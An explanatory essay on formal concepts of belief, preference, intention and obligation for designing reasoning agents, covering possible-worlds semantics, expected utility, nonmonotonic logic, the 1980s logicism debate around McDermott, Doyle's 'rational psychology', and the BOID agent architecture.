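# Formal concepts for preferences, plans and intentions in designing reasoning agents

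## What it takes to formalise a state of mind

Formal theories of preference, planning and intention define, in mathematical terms, the states of mind that lead an agent to act. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers and economists built much of this theory to study human choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because everyday words are too imprecise for designing machines that pursue goals. A designer has to decide what a goal is, how it differs from a wish, and what should happen to a plan when circumstances change. Logic, the study of what follows from what, and decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, both provide some exact replacements for everyday terms. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist who in the 1980s proposed a search for the mathematics that best fits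 minds and called it "rational psychology", drew on both fields, along with psychology and the philosophy of mind. Whether these fields together supply the terms a designer needs is an open question, and stating it clearly requires a few basic tools.

### Attitudes and propositions

Suppose Nora believes that the shop shuts at six, wants to have bread this evening, and intends to leave the house at five. Believing, wanting and intending are attitudes, which are states of mind directed at a proposition (the thing believed, wanted or intended). Attitude and proposition can vary separately. Nora believes that the shop shuts at six, while a neighbour who dislikes the noise may want it to shut at six. Nora may also go from merely wanting to leave at five to intending to do so. The proposition stays the same, but the attitude plays a different part in her later thinking and acting. In *Artificial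 Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, Doyle (1988) uses such roles to fix the meaning of "belief", "desire" and "intention". He treats them as primitive terms and stipulates what each does in the agent's deciding and acting.

The usual definition of a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a way everything could be. The proposition that the shop shuts at six is the set of all worlds in which it does. These worlds can differ in other ways, such as whether it is raining. Logic then becomes simple operations on sets. Two propositions are both true in the worlds that belong to both sets. One proposition implies another when every world in the first set is also in the second. A collection of beliefs is consistent when at least one world belongs to all of them.

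Doyle splits each world into a state of the agent and a state of its environment, so propositions can be about Nora's own mind ("Nora still intends to leave at five") as well as about shops. An agent that reasons about its own reasoning needs both kinds. Doyle simplifies by making each world a single instant. But leaving at five spans a period of time, and he concedes that a proper treatment of intentions needs whole histories.

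The link between an attitude and these sets came from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In a passage of 1969 reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he wrote that to ascribe any propositional attitude to a person is to divide the possible worlds into two classes, the worlds in accordance with the attitude and the worlds incompatible with it. This gives a reading for a modal operator, an expression such as "necessarily" or "Nora believes that" which attaches to a sentence and makes a new one:

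"Nora believes that p" is true in a world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what Nora believes in w.

Logicians call those compatible worlds accessible from w. Suppose only two facts matter, whether the shop shuts at six and whether it has any bread left, which makes four possible worlds. Nora has read the opening hours but has heard nothing about the bread, so two worlds are accessible to her. The shop shuts at six in both, so she believes that it does. It has bread in only one of them, so she believes neither that there is bread nor that there is none. The operator can also apply to itself. If the same two worlds are accessible from each of them, then "Nora does not believe there is bread" is true in both, and she believes that she does not believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) works through a case with the same structure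 for knowledge, using a clucking hen and a silent dog in a yard that the listener cannot see.

Knowledge and belief share this definition but differ in which worlds are accessible. Whatever someone knows is true, so for knowledge the actual world must always be accessible. For belief it need not be, because beliefs can be false. If the shop changed its hours last week, Nora is wrong about them, and the actual world is not among those she has left open. Other principles correspond to other properties of accessibility. The principle that whoever knows something knows that she knows it holds without exception exactly when accessibility is transitive, meaning that any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. Disputes about minds can therefore be recast as disputes about a relation between worlds, which are easier to conduct, but mathematics cannot settle which relation is right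 for people.

### Actions, probabilities and utilities

Sets of accessible worlds show what Nora has ruled out. They do not show how likely she thinks the remaining worlds are, or how much she would like them, and decision theory adds numbers for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a decision by three kinds of item. Acts are things the agent can do, states are things outside her control, and outcomes are what results from an act in a state. All of them are propositions, sets of possibilities, so this is still the vocabulary of the logicians. A probability between 0 and 1 measures how likely something is, often understood as the agent's degree of confidence in it. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, which decision theorists today mostly read as a measure of the agent's preferences. The expected utility of an act A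 is then an average over the outcomes o, weighted by how probable A makes each of them:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Someone setting out on a long walk wonders whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she will be dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. Without it she will be wet if it rains (utility 0) and dry with her hands free if it does not (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theory's only rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

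If the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice is reversed. The utilities must therefore represent how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as how she ranks them.

Numerical utilities are usually defined through gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Setting the ends at 1 and 5 instead would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences,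 because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be used to compare how much two travellers like Bangkok. The method also assumes that the traveller can rank every pair of options, a property called completeness, which real agents often lack.

### Conclusions that a reasoner can withdraw

If all penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is a bird. This inference is deductive because the conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are true. Adding premises can only rule out some of those worlds, so any conclusion that followed from the original premises still follows. Logicians call this property monotony.

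Much everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that adding a premise can make a reasoner withdraw a conclusion. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, since birds usually do, but will withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) surveys the formal systems that logicians have built for this kind of reasoning. These systems still follow principles. A common one gives priority to the rule with the more specific condition, so the rule that penguins usually don't fly overrides the rule that birds usually do, and the reasoner concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. Many of the systems also keep a weakened form of monotony, in which adding an existing conclusion to the premises never makes the reasoner withdraw any other conclusion. A reasoner may also withdraw a conclusion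 without learning anything new, after noticing a conflict in the information she had from the start.

This is easily confused with the more ordinary fact that minds change over time. When Nora leaves home at five o'clock, she stops believing that she is at home, and describing that takes no special logic. As Doyle points out, each of her momentary states could be consistent and contain everything that follows from it by ordinary deduction, and she would still lose beliefs from one moment to the next. He extends the point into an argument against logicism, the view in AI that designers should write knowledge in logic and that most reasoning is deduction from it. Deduction only adds conclusions, and the conclusions are beliefs, whereas reasoning also drops beliefs and changes desires and intentions. Doyle credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with the view that a proof is a timeless structure,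 while reasoning is something an agent does.

That is a good argument against using logic as a recipe for thinking. It leaves logic untouched as a language for describing thinkers.

### Describing an agent and building one

Doyle distinguishes a theory of an agent from the agent's own contents: "The agent is a model of the theory, not the theory itself". "Model" has its logical sense here, a thing of which the theory's statements are true. Doyle compares this to meteorology, where someone could write a theory of the weather in logic and deduce tomorrow's storm from it without implying that the clouds perform deductions. Similarly, a designer can work out what a robot will do next even if the robot contains none of that reasoning. On Doyle's account, a machine whose mind was only the theory, deriving more and more statements about its own history, would have no beliefs at all, because it would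 never be in any one state at a time.

Doyle had already shown how such a description might go. *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems* (Doyle, 1983) specifies a system by listing its possible components and the total states in which each may occur. One example is a theory of memory by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, in which a part of the mind called a K-line switches on a set of other parts. Doyle specifies this in one line, which requires every permitted state that contains the K-line to contain the parts connected to it. The specification is exact, and it does not require anything inside the mind to be a sentence or an inference.

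Decision theory raises the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of expected utility: to say how people should choose, to describe how they do choose, and to predict their choices without modelling the mechanism behind them. People's choices depart from it in many situations, which weakens the claims about what they do but leaves open what they should do. Psychologists divide in a similar way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some use formal models of rationality to explain why behaviour succeeds as well as it does, and many go on to claim that the mind's computations approximately follow the model. Its article on rationality adds that large language models reason impressively in words without appearing to rest on any formal theory of reasoning, and it asks whether such systems make the theories unnecessary. The distinction between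 describing a system and building one suggests that they need not, since a theory of preference could be true of a system even if nobody built the theory into it. Finding out requires examining what the system does.

### Four tests for a formal concept

A definition can be perfectly exact and still be a bad definition of belief or preference. There are four things worth asking of one.

A formalisation should draw the distinctions that matter, such as the one between indifference and indecision. A parent who would be equally glad to please any of several children is indifferent between them, while a parent who has never compared them is undecided. Doyle treats a preference as a list of ranked pairs. If the parent is indifferent between two children, the list includes the pair in both directions, and if the parent hasn't compared them, it leaves the pair out. A single utility function cannot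 represent a missing comparison, because it gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. This matters for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, which may choose at random if its owner is indifferent but should ask her if she is undecided.

A definition should also have no false consequences, but the possible-worlds definition of belief implies that people believe everything that follows logically from what they believe. Suppose Nora believes p, and q follows logically from p. Then p is true in every world accessible to her. Since q is true wherever p is, q is also true in all those worlds, so by the definition she believes q. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would therefore believe all their consequences, including those no mathematician has yet found. Nora would also believe every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every world. Philosophers call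 this the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka himself granted in 1962, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a person who knows p may fail to see that q follows.

There are several repairs, each with a drawback. One adds "impossible" worlds, in which contradictions can be true, to those a confused reasoner considers possible. This blocks the inference, but without further conditions on those worlds it also blocks every other principle about belief. Another repair treats the operator as describing only implicit belief, and counts a belief as explicit when the agent is also aware of the proposition. This keeps the definition but changes the concept it defines. The change is harmless if a designer wants to know what a machine's stored information implies, but it is a mistake to use the definition if she expects the machine to act on those implications.

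Formalising a state of mind also requires clear meaning. Without it, Doyle argues, nobody can tell whether two representations in a system mean the same thing, or whether an inference preserves their meaning or adds a new assumption. His example is a shorthand common in AI programs, where one description "inherits" from another. A programmer who has already described lions can describe tigers as the same, except that they look different and live in India. The programmer means only "ditto", but translating the link between the two descriptions as a logical implication would produce the false claim that tigers are lions.

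Finally, someone has to be able to compute with the concept, or at least approximate it. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possible worlds. Doyle judged that no machine, however fast, could carry out ideal expected-utility reasoning. It would require enormous numbers of probabilities that nobody has ever considered (his example is the probability that a gazelle has cancer) and searches through chains of inference whose number grows exponentially with their length. An ideal that no agent can reach may still be useful as a standard for judging approximations. Some psychologists think human minds approximate such an ideal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a proposal that people draw samples from probabilities instead of calculating with them, which would produce some of the errors people characteristically make.

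## The proposal to find the mathematics that fits minds

Doyle's proposal grew partly out of a dispute about how AI researchers should write down what everybody knows. In 1978 the AI researcher Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to express commonsense knowledge in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements built from words such as "all", "some", "and" and "not". His *Naive Physics Manifesto* drew on earlier work by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to give sentences of this language a meaning by specifying which object each name stands for and which relation each predicate stands for. Every sentence is then either true or false. Hayes suggested that Tarski's method would let researchers study knowledge without writing programs.

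Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, was a prominent advocate of this approach until he lost faith in it. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) reconstructed the case for logicism and then argued against it. Several colleagues, including Doyle, wrote replies.

### The premises of logicism

McDermott's reconstruction starts from a premise he thought almost everyone in AI would accept, that programs need a lot of knowledge. This knowledge has to be represented in the program somehow. Logicists add that researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program, because those who start with the program will give too little attention to the knowledge. Writing it down requires a notation and a theory of what the notation's expressions mean. Logicists adopted Tarski's theory because, in McDermott's words, "there is no other candidate" (quoted in Birnbaum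 1991, *Rigor mortis*).

So far the argument covers how to record knowledge but not how a program would use it. McDermott thought logicists filled this gap with an unspoken premise, that a significant amount of thought is deduction. His paper clip example shows why they need this premise. Suppose a researcher has written axioms about wires, holes and keys, and wants a program to work out that a paper clip could serve as a key chain. If reasoning is deduction, she can test her axioms without a program by checking whether the conclusion follows from them. But the test is unreliable if reasoning is mostly something else, because the conclusion might follow from axioms that no practical program could use, and a good program might reach it from facts that do not imply it.

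Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, treated "What is logicism?" as the first question to answer, and the replies differ over which premise to give up. Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected the first premise. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, pointed out that an organisation can have a great deal of knowledge and still be weak because it is badly managed. A logicist can grant this, since it shows only that knowledge is not enough. His other point is a stronger objection. Organisations have abilities that emerge from the way their members work together, and nobody seems to have represented those abilities anywhere. If minds are similar, a complete list of what an agent knows would leave out part of what it can do.

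### How much of thinking is deduction

McDermott's objection to the unspoken premise rests largely on examples. "Unfortunately," he wrote, "very few interesting inferences are deductions." Someone who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it got there reasons from an effect to a likely cause, but the cup's presence does not logically imply that cause. McDermott also thought that people who make plans do not prove that the plans will work.

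McCarthy replied in unpublished remarks, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He accepted McDermott's summary of logicism and agreed that explaining the cup takes more than deduction, but he held that deduction is still needed. In his account, a planner has to find a simplified model of her situation and convince herself that it is good enough for her purpose, which requires other kinds of reasoning as well as deduction. Within the model, she does something very like proving that the plan will work, and this may be most of her thinking if the plan is elaborate.

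*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note among McCarthy's files, replaces McDermott's question with that of which inferences people can usefully carry out by deduction. Someone who learns that a triangle has equal sides and concludes that its angles are equal may just be picturing the triangle, but geometry makes it possible to treat the same step as a deduction. Similarly, a programmer could always look at an ALGOL program and see that it tests for prime numbers, but this became a deduction only after someone had worked out a formal semantics for the language. Each such extension of deduction took years and often required new concepts. McDermott's examples might therefore show only which subjects still lack the mathematics needed to reason about them deductively.

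This is a good answer to the charge that deduction covers too little, but it does not explain how a reasoner decides what to deduce. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik (1987), researchers at Xerox, argued that deduction can test whether a step is sound but cannot generate candidate solutions or judge which is better. A logicist can try to add a metatheory, a second set of axioms about how to use the first. McDermott had considered this defence and thought it empty, because there was nothing to say about metatheories in general and too much to say about any particular one. If they could have arbitrary power, he wrote, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". Bobrow and Stefik accepted this conclusion but did not see it as a problem, arguing that good programmers can control a search in principled and general ways.

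McCarthy put his own hopes in nonmonotonic reasoning. In *Logic in AI*, McCarthy (1986) describes a difficulty with it that Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician working with him, had found. Blocks A, B and C are on a table. A robot tries to put A on B, then B on C. Moving a block normally succeeds unless something is on top of it. People expect the first action to succeed and the second to fail, because A is now on top of B. McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts permit. But the axioms specify only that each action succeeds unless something abnormal happens and that the two cannot both succeed. One abnormality is therefore enough whether the first action succeeds and blocks the second, or the first fails for no reason and the second succeeds. The axioms treat the two actions symmetrically, so no logic applied to them will favour the expected result.

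McDermott had a similar example in which someone shoots a man called Fred. Giving priority to earlier events handles both cases, but McCarthy doubted this was the general solution, because people also reason about the past from the present. In October 1986 he reported that his group had two new formalisms that handled the Fred example, so the technical problem was less hopeless than McDermott had suggested. But the repair requires ranking which assumptions to keep when they conflict, and the facts about the blocks do not provide that ranking.

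### Inference and implication

Gilbert Harman had already drawn the distinction between implication and inference on which Doyle's reply depends. Implication is a relation between propositions. For example, p and "if p then q" together imply q. Inference is a change in what somebody believes. Logicians blur the two when they call the pattern "from p and if p then q, infer q" a rule of inference. Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that the implication always holds, but the corresponding advice about belief is sometimes bad.

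Suppose Nora believes that the shop shuts at six, and that if it shuts at six, its lights are off by seven. She walks past at seven and sees the lights on. Her two beliefs imply that the lights are off, but instead of concluding this, she should give up one of the beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. Even when nothing conflicts, a conclusion may not be worth drawing. Her belief that the shop shuts at six implies that it shuts at six or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar statements. Storing them all would use up a finite mind's memory.

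Harman does not think that logic works as a list of prohibitions either. Someone who encounters a paradox may be right to tolerate the contradiction for now if she has no time to resolve it and can keep it from affecting the rest of her thinking. Anyone who knows she is fallible should also believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which makes it impossible for all her beliefs to be true together. Probability supports the same view. If ten independent beliefs each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction follows logically from them but has a probability of only about 0.35.

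Harman found no serious objection to the view that logic is simply a body of very general truths, like physics but more abstract. But he still felt that logic must have some special connection with reasoning. He proposed that recognising implications helps people to explain things, and reported that this theory failed.

### From activity to preferences and plans

Doyle agreed with most of McDermott's criticisms but thought McDermott had rejected a good method along with a bad theory. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), he starts from the point that reasoning is something an agent does. Whether an inference is worth drawing depends on what it is likely to lead to and how much the agent values the result. Most valid deductions are a waste of effort, and designers of theorem-proving programs work hard to prevent them. Beliefs alone therefore cannot determine which inferences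 an agent should make. Two agents with the same beliefs, Doyle writes, might be "intelligent or stupid, competent or comatose, depending on their motivations".

A logicist could reply that values can also be beliefs. Hewitt recalls that McCarthy once introduced a predicate SHOULD, so that a program might deduce SHOULD(WALK(I, CAR)) and then walk to the car. But something has to make the program act on such sentences. Harman discusses a similar gap in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and that they imply the conclusion, but does not draw it. Achilles keeps adding premises, which never helps, because the tortoise is not disposed to draw conclusions from what he accepts.

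Hewitt adds the practical difficulty that deduction cannot weigh conflicting aims against each other. A company that wants both profit and market share can deduce from the first aim that it should raise a price and from the second that it should not. Hewitt recommended debate and negotiation, while decision theorists would look for a utility function. A modest version of Doyle's step still holds after these replies, because a designer can store values as sentences, but the agent also needs some way to weigh them and some tendency to act on the outcome.

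Doyle then defined knowledge as the grounds of reasoning, so that it includes an agent's preferences and plans as well as its factual beliefs. McDermott had concluded that without the deduction premise researchers could only start programming. Doyle answered that they could still write the knowledge down first, provided that they wrote down all of it. Programs already contain preferences and plans, but in a form much harder to read than a programmer's explanation of the same behaviour. Researchers in automatic programming were recovering plans from finished programs and building programs from plans, so plans and programs were evidently separable. Describing an agent also differs from building one, so the programmer could still implement the preferences in whatever way was efficient.

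Bobrow and Stefik thought that specifying first was a mistake. They had built expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement, and found that much of the knowledge the programs need is in no textbook and the specialist does not think to mention it. It comes out when she watches a stupid program go wrong. Their experience is strong evidence against specifying in advance what a mind contains, such as what a particular doctor knows, but much weaker evidence against defining in advance what a preference or a plan is.

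Doyle's method was also more experimental than they implied. His lecture notes *How To Frame It* (Doyle, 1986) describe formalisation as a cycle with no stopping point, in which trial computations help show whether a draft theory captures its subject. But he warned against letting questions of computation shape the theory too early. The disagreement was over how much thinking should come before the first program.

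Specifying preferences and plans requires exact concepts of preference and plan, and Doyle judged most of the known formal concepts inadequate. The aim of rational psychology was to find better ones.

### A science of all possible minds

Doyle (1983), in *What is Rational Psychology?*, took the name "rational psychology" from rational mechanics, the mathematical study of force and motion that began with Newton. "Rational" means that the investigator works by reason alone, leaving experiments and engineering to others. The agents under study need not be rational. Doyle defines a psychology as a specification of the structure and behaviour of some agent, and a mind as the realisation of a psychology in an agent. He therefore counts vending machines and logically omniscient beings as possible minds.

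The aim is to classify all these minds as mathematicians classify groups. A group is a set with an operation that obeys a few axioms. Rotating a square by quarter turns gives a group with four elements, and so does adding hours on a four-hour clock. The two are isomorphic, which means relabelling the elements of one turns it into the other. Every group of four elements has one of two structures. In one, applying any element twice gets you back to the start, while in the other it sometimes does not. A mathematician who knows which structure a group has can deduce its other properties.

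A vending machine illustrates the corresponding idea for minds. If a drink costs two coins, the machine has two states, empty and holding one coin. The first coin takes it from empty to holding one coin, and the second produces a drink and returns it to empty. One machine may do this with levers and another with a chip, but their states match one to one and they have the same psychology. A third machine also keeps track of whether its sign is lit, which gives it four states. Ignoring the sign reduces its description to that of the simpler machines. Mathematicians call such a simplifying map a homomorphism. *The Foundations of Psychology* (Doyle, 1991) uses the same idea to describe one person's psychology as a more detailed version of human psychology in general.

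In this scheme, psychology looks for the psychologies that human beings realise, and AI looks for interesting ones that computers can realise. Doyle refused to limit the subject to what physics allows. He pointed out that some facts about whole numbers are easiest to prove using complex numbers, and thought that studying ideal minds might similarly make ordinary ones easier to understand.

The comparison with groups has weaknesses. Group theorists begin with a definition of a group, whereas Doyle concedes that it may be impossible to define the class of possible minds in advance. He also says that minds with the same classification should be isomorphic "in some natural sense", but does not specify which sense. For vending machines the choice is fairly obvious. For people, one theorist may require the matching to preserve beliefs and preferences, while another requires it to preserve only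 observable choices. They would sort the same minds into different classes, and deciding between them would require already knowing which concepts matter.

Doyle did not claim to know which mathematics fits minds. He rejected the assumption that the right vocabulary must be purely logical, decision-theoretic, neurological, behavioural or Freudian. He listed useful sources including logic, game theory, mathematical economics, linguistics, the theory of computation and theories of perception, but suspected that much of the necessary mathematics did not exist yet. His precedent was the attempt to give meanings to computer programs. Programs can take other programs as input, including themselves, and every proposed theory had either failed to handle this or become too complicated to trust until the logician Dana Scott discovered suitable mathematical structures. The note on ALGOL in McCarthy's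 files makes much the same observation in defence of logicism. Both sides expected progress to require new concepts, but they disagreed about whether those concepts would be part of logic.

### What would make one concept fitter than another

Rational psychology is supposed to use "the most fit mathematical concepts", so it needs a way to compare candidates. Doyle's lecture notes start with two standards from the logician Michael Beeson. A formal theory is adequate to an informal subject if it can represent every concept, argument and result in that subject. It is faithful if its basic concepts and axioms all correspond to something in the subject. But Doyle doubts that a good theory must meet either standard, because people's intuitions may contradict one another, and physicists arrived at relativity and quantum theory by abandoning intuitive concepts.

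Without fidelity, the remaining standards are more general. Doyle asks whether a theory is consistent, whether it rules out unintended interpretations, and whether someone could simplify it, extend it, separate ideas that vary independently, or compute with it more efficiently. These tests can eliminate a bad theory, but two good theories may do better on different ones, and Doyle offers no rule for trading simplicity against scope. In the 1983 paper he calls the choice that remains a matter of taste. Physicists can appeal to experiment, and the nearest equivalent for a designer is to build an agent to the specification and see whether it does anything she did not want, returning to the cycle that Bobrow and Stefik recommended.

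The standards sometimes coincide. McDermott had complained that nonmonotonic logic is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out all its consequences. Doyle replied that theorists had failed to distinguish between revising beliefs, adopting assumptions and logical consistency. Once he separated them and treated defaults as preferences for making particular assumptions, the theory became computable. The conceptual distinction thus also solved a practical problem, and results of this kind would justify the programme.

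Conflict within a single mind is a harder test. In Hewitt's example, one small theory of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant may imply that it is safe on a given date and another that it is not, and an organisation may have to work with both. Birnbaum observes that Tarski's semantics handles this badly, because contradictory sentences have no model, and a single error can make a large store of knowledge as meaningless as gibberish. The possible-worlds definition of belief has the same flaw. If Nora's beliefs contradict each other, no world is compatible with all of them. Every proposition is then vacuously true in all the worlds compatible with her beliefs, so by the definition she believes everything. A better concept of belief would let her be wrong about one matter and sensible about the rest.

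Birnbaum doubted that researchers should be defining "belief" and "knowledge". He compared the attempt to biologists trying to define "life" a hundred years earlier. He preferred to say that a representation gets its meaning from the part it plays in an agent's thought, perception and action. For example, "prime number" means less to him than to a number theorist because he draws fewer inferences with it. If he is right, nobody can state what an agent knows entirely apart from what it does, as the logicists hoped to.

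Doyle's programme can accommodate much of this, since he allowed that the best theory might drop the everyday concepts. It is still practical to begin with them, because designers and users have no other words for what they want a machine to do. However, a programmer who labels a list "intentions" has not given the machine any intentions. McCarthy sensibly proposed that theorists may use ordinary words as reminders of what their technical terms are for, provided that nobody reintroduces the ordinary connotations without changing the axioms.

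### Whether the classification ever came

Doyle never produced the promised classification of minds. In 1983 he declined to recommend formal specification to AI as a quick route to benefits, because "complete ignorance" prevailed about which mathematical structures to use. His later work returned to mechanics, the subject after which he had named rational psychology. *Matter, Mind and Mechanics* (Doyle, 2000) proposed that the axioms of modern mechanics apply, directly or with slight changes, to some psychological and economic systems. People already speak of mental inertia and of forcing themselves to concentrate. Doyle's book *Extending Mechanics to Minds* aims to turn such metaphors into statements that are literally true or false, and to use them to describe how hard it is to change one's mind or break a habit.

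The change of direction is consistent with the original proposal, which left open where the right concepts would come from. It also suggests that Doyle thought the existing concepts had achieved little. In the book he takes the continuing lack of consensus about the basic characteristics of mind as a sign that few of the old philosophical questions had become technical ones. His main claim for the mechanical theory was that it would allow some of these questions to be investigated mathematically, and he did not expect it to answer them soon.

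## Which attitudes a theory of mind needs

Doyle's *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* treats an agent's history as a sequence of states and each state as a set of attitudes. For example, Nora's state at noon might contain a belief that the shop shuts at six, a desire for bread and an intention to leave at five. If she drops the intention at one o'clock, her next state is a different set. Doyle leaves hopes, fears, emotions and skills out of his vocabulary, and claims only that belief, desire and intention are enough to express the basic structure of rational and intentional action. Other researchers have used larger vocabularies, which makes it possible to test that claim.

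### Six kinds of attitude

Each of the three attitudes has an absolute form, which concerns a single proposition, and a relative form, which compares propositions.

| | Absolute form | Relative form |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Belief: the shop shuts at six | Likelihood: rain is likelier than snow |
| Desire | Desire: there is bread this evening | Preference: sun is better than rain |
| Intention | Intention: leave at five | Priority: buy the bread before posting the letter |

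An agent satisfies an intention by doing a particular thing, as Nora does when she leaves at five. It respects or violates a priority only through the order in which it does other things.

Doyle treats an attitude as an element of the agent's state and uses a separate function to give its meaning. The functions β, δ and ι assign a proposition to each belief, desire and intention, respectively. Three more functions assign an order over propositions to each likelihood, preference and priority. Each order is a reflexive and transitive set of pairs (P, Q), where each pair means that Q ranks at least as high as P.

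Suppose x is Nora's preference for sun over rain. Let P_sun be the set of worlds in which the sun is shining and P_rain the set in which it is raining. The function for preferences, π, gives

π(x) = {(P_rain, P_sun)} ∪ 1

where 1 is the set of all pairs (P, P). The first pair puts sun at least as high as rain. The reverse pair is missing, so Nora strictly prefers sun. The pairs in 1 only make the order reflexive. No pair compares snow with anything else, so x leaves snow unranked.

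A state may contain several preferences. Combining them means pooling their pairs and adding any others that transitivity requires. If Nora also prefers rain to snow, the pool includes (P_snow, P_rain), and transitivity adds (P_snow, P_sun). If she then comes to prefer snow to sun, sun ranks strictly below itself in the combined order, so her preferences are inconsistent. Each of the three preferences is consistent on its own, so the inconsistency is a property of the whole state.

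The meaning functions also depend on the agent's current situation, so an intention to answer the next letter can concern a different letter tomorrow, although the stored element has not changed. One element may serve as several attitudes at once. If x is only a belief, δ still assigns it the set of all worlds, which amounts to desiring nothing in particular.

Doyle defines "belief", "desire" and "intention" by their roles in deciding and acting because he wants to cover agents quite unlike people. His agents may change any desire from one instant to the next, whereas philosophers and economists usually treat preferences as fixed or slow to change. AI programmers also have their own names for much the same things, such as "goal" for a desire and "agenda" for a set of intentions. In this sense, a robot's intentions are the part of its state that its procedure for acting uses in a particular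 way. For example, a list in a robot's program holds intentions if the program takes its next task from that list, whether or not the robot feels resolved.

### Acting on intentions and acting on desires

Doyle calls an action deliberate when intentions drive it. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Select the next intention.
2. Select a method for carrying it out.
3. Carry it out by that method.
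4. Go back to the first step.

Suppose Nora intends to buy bread and post a letter, and gives the bread priority. She selects the intention to buy bread, chooses to cycle to the shop instead of walking, buys a loaf, and then turns to the letter. The simplest agent that works this way is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its instructions are already in order and each has exactly one method, so it has almost nothing to select. A more elaborate agent would also form new intentions and revise old ones.

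Wanton action is driven by desires:

1. Select a desire.
2. Select an action relevant to satisfying it.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Go back to the first step.

The General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, has close to the minimum set of attitudes. It used a fixed table to look up which actions were relevant to each difference between the present situation and the desired one. A wanton Nora might set out to buy bread, want a rest more when she is halfway there, and sit down until the shop has shut. Setting out was a sensible first step, but nothing in her state commits her to taking the next one.

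A wanton agent can be rational. If it always selects its strongest desire, and the action with the highest expected utility for satisfying it, it behaves much like the ideal agent of decision theory. A deliberate agent can be irrational if it carries out a plan that it judges to be bad. Desires and intentions can also conflict, as when a dieter is offered dessert. Doyle calls it weakness of will if the dieter acts on the desire and strength of will if the dieter acts on the intention. If the dieter had only desires, one would simply outweigh the other. Philosophers dispute whether a more elaborate account using only beliefs and desires could capture the distinction between weakness and strength of will.

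Intentions also distinguish the effects an agent aims at from the other effects of its actions. If Nora opens the windows to air the house, the house also gets cold, but she intends only to let in fresh air. Decision theory treats the two effects alike, and so did most AI programs of the time. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER, which corrected errors in its own plans, had to analyse its goals afterwards to work out which changes it had intended.

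Doyle used this vocabulary to characterise the main schools of AI by the two kinds of attitude each concentrated on. Logicists used absolute beliefs and absolute desires, represented as facts and goals. Search theorists used absolute beliefs and utilities, as in a chess program that scores positions. Proceduralists, who stored knowledge as procedures to run, used beliefs and intentions. The classification is rough, but it explains some familiar weaknesses. Absolute goals do not indicate which of two unachieved goals matters more, and a procedure that does not include its purpose can keep running after that purpose has lapsed. None of the three pairs explicitly includes likelihoods.

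### Obligations

A theory of mind would need a further attitude if two agents could have all the same beliefs, desires and intentions, in both forms, and still need different descriptions. Suppose Nora has promised to visit her neighbour but does not want to go. A designer could store the promise as a belief, but believing that she promised would not by itself motivate her to go. Storing it as a desire would give her a motive but would not distinguish duty from inclination.

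*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires as a fourth component of an agent. It treats desires as internal motives and obligations as external ones. Ordinary programs rarely represent norms because their designers build them never to break any. An autonomous agent can break a norm, so it needs to represent the norm to weigh it against other considerations.

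Each component contains rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent starts with a set of observations and adds conclusions to it. A rule applies if its condition is in the set and the negation of its conclusion is not. When several rules apply, the agent uses the one from the highest-ranked component, then returns to its belief rules to see what follows. The four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues keep only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. The ranking defines the type of agent. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the opposite.

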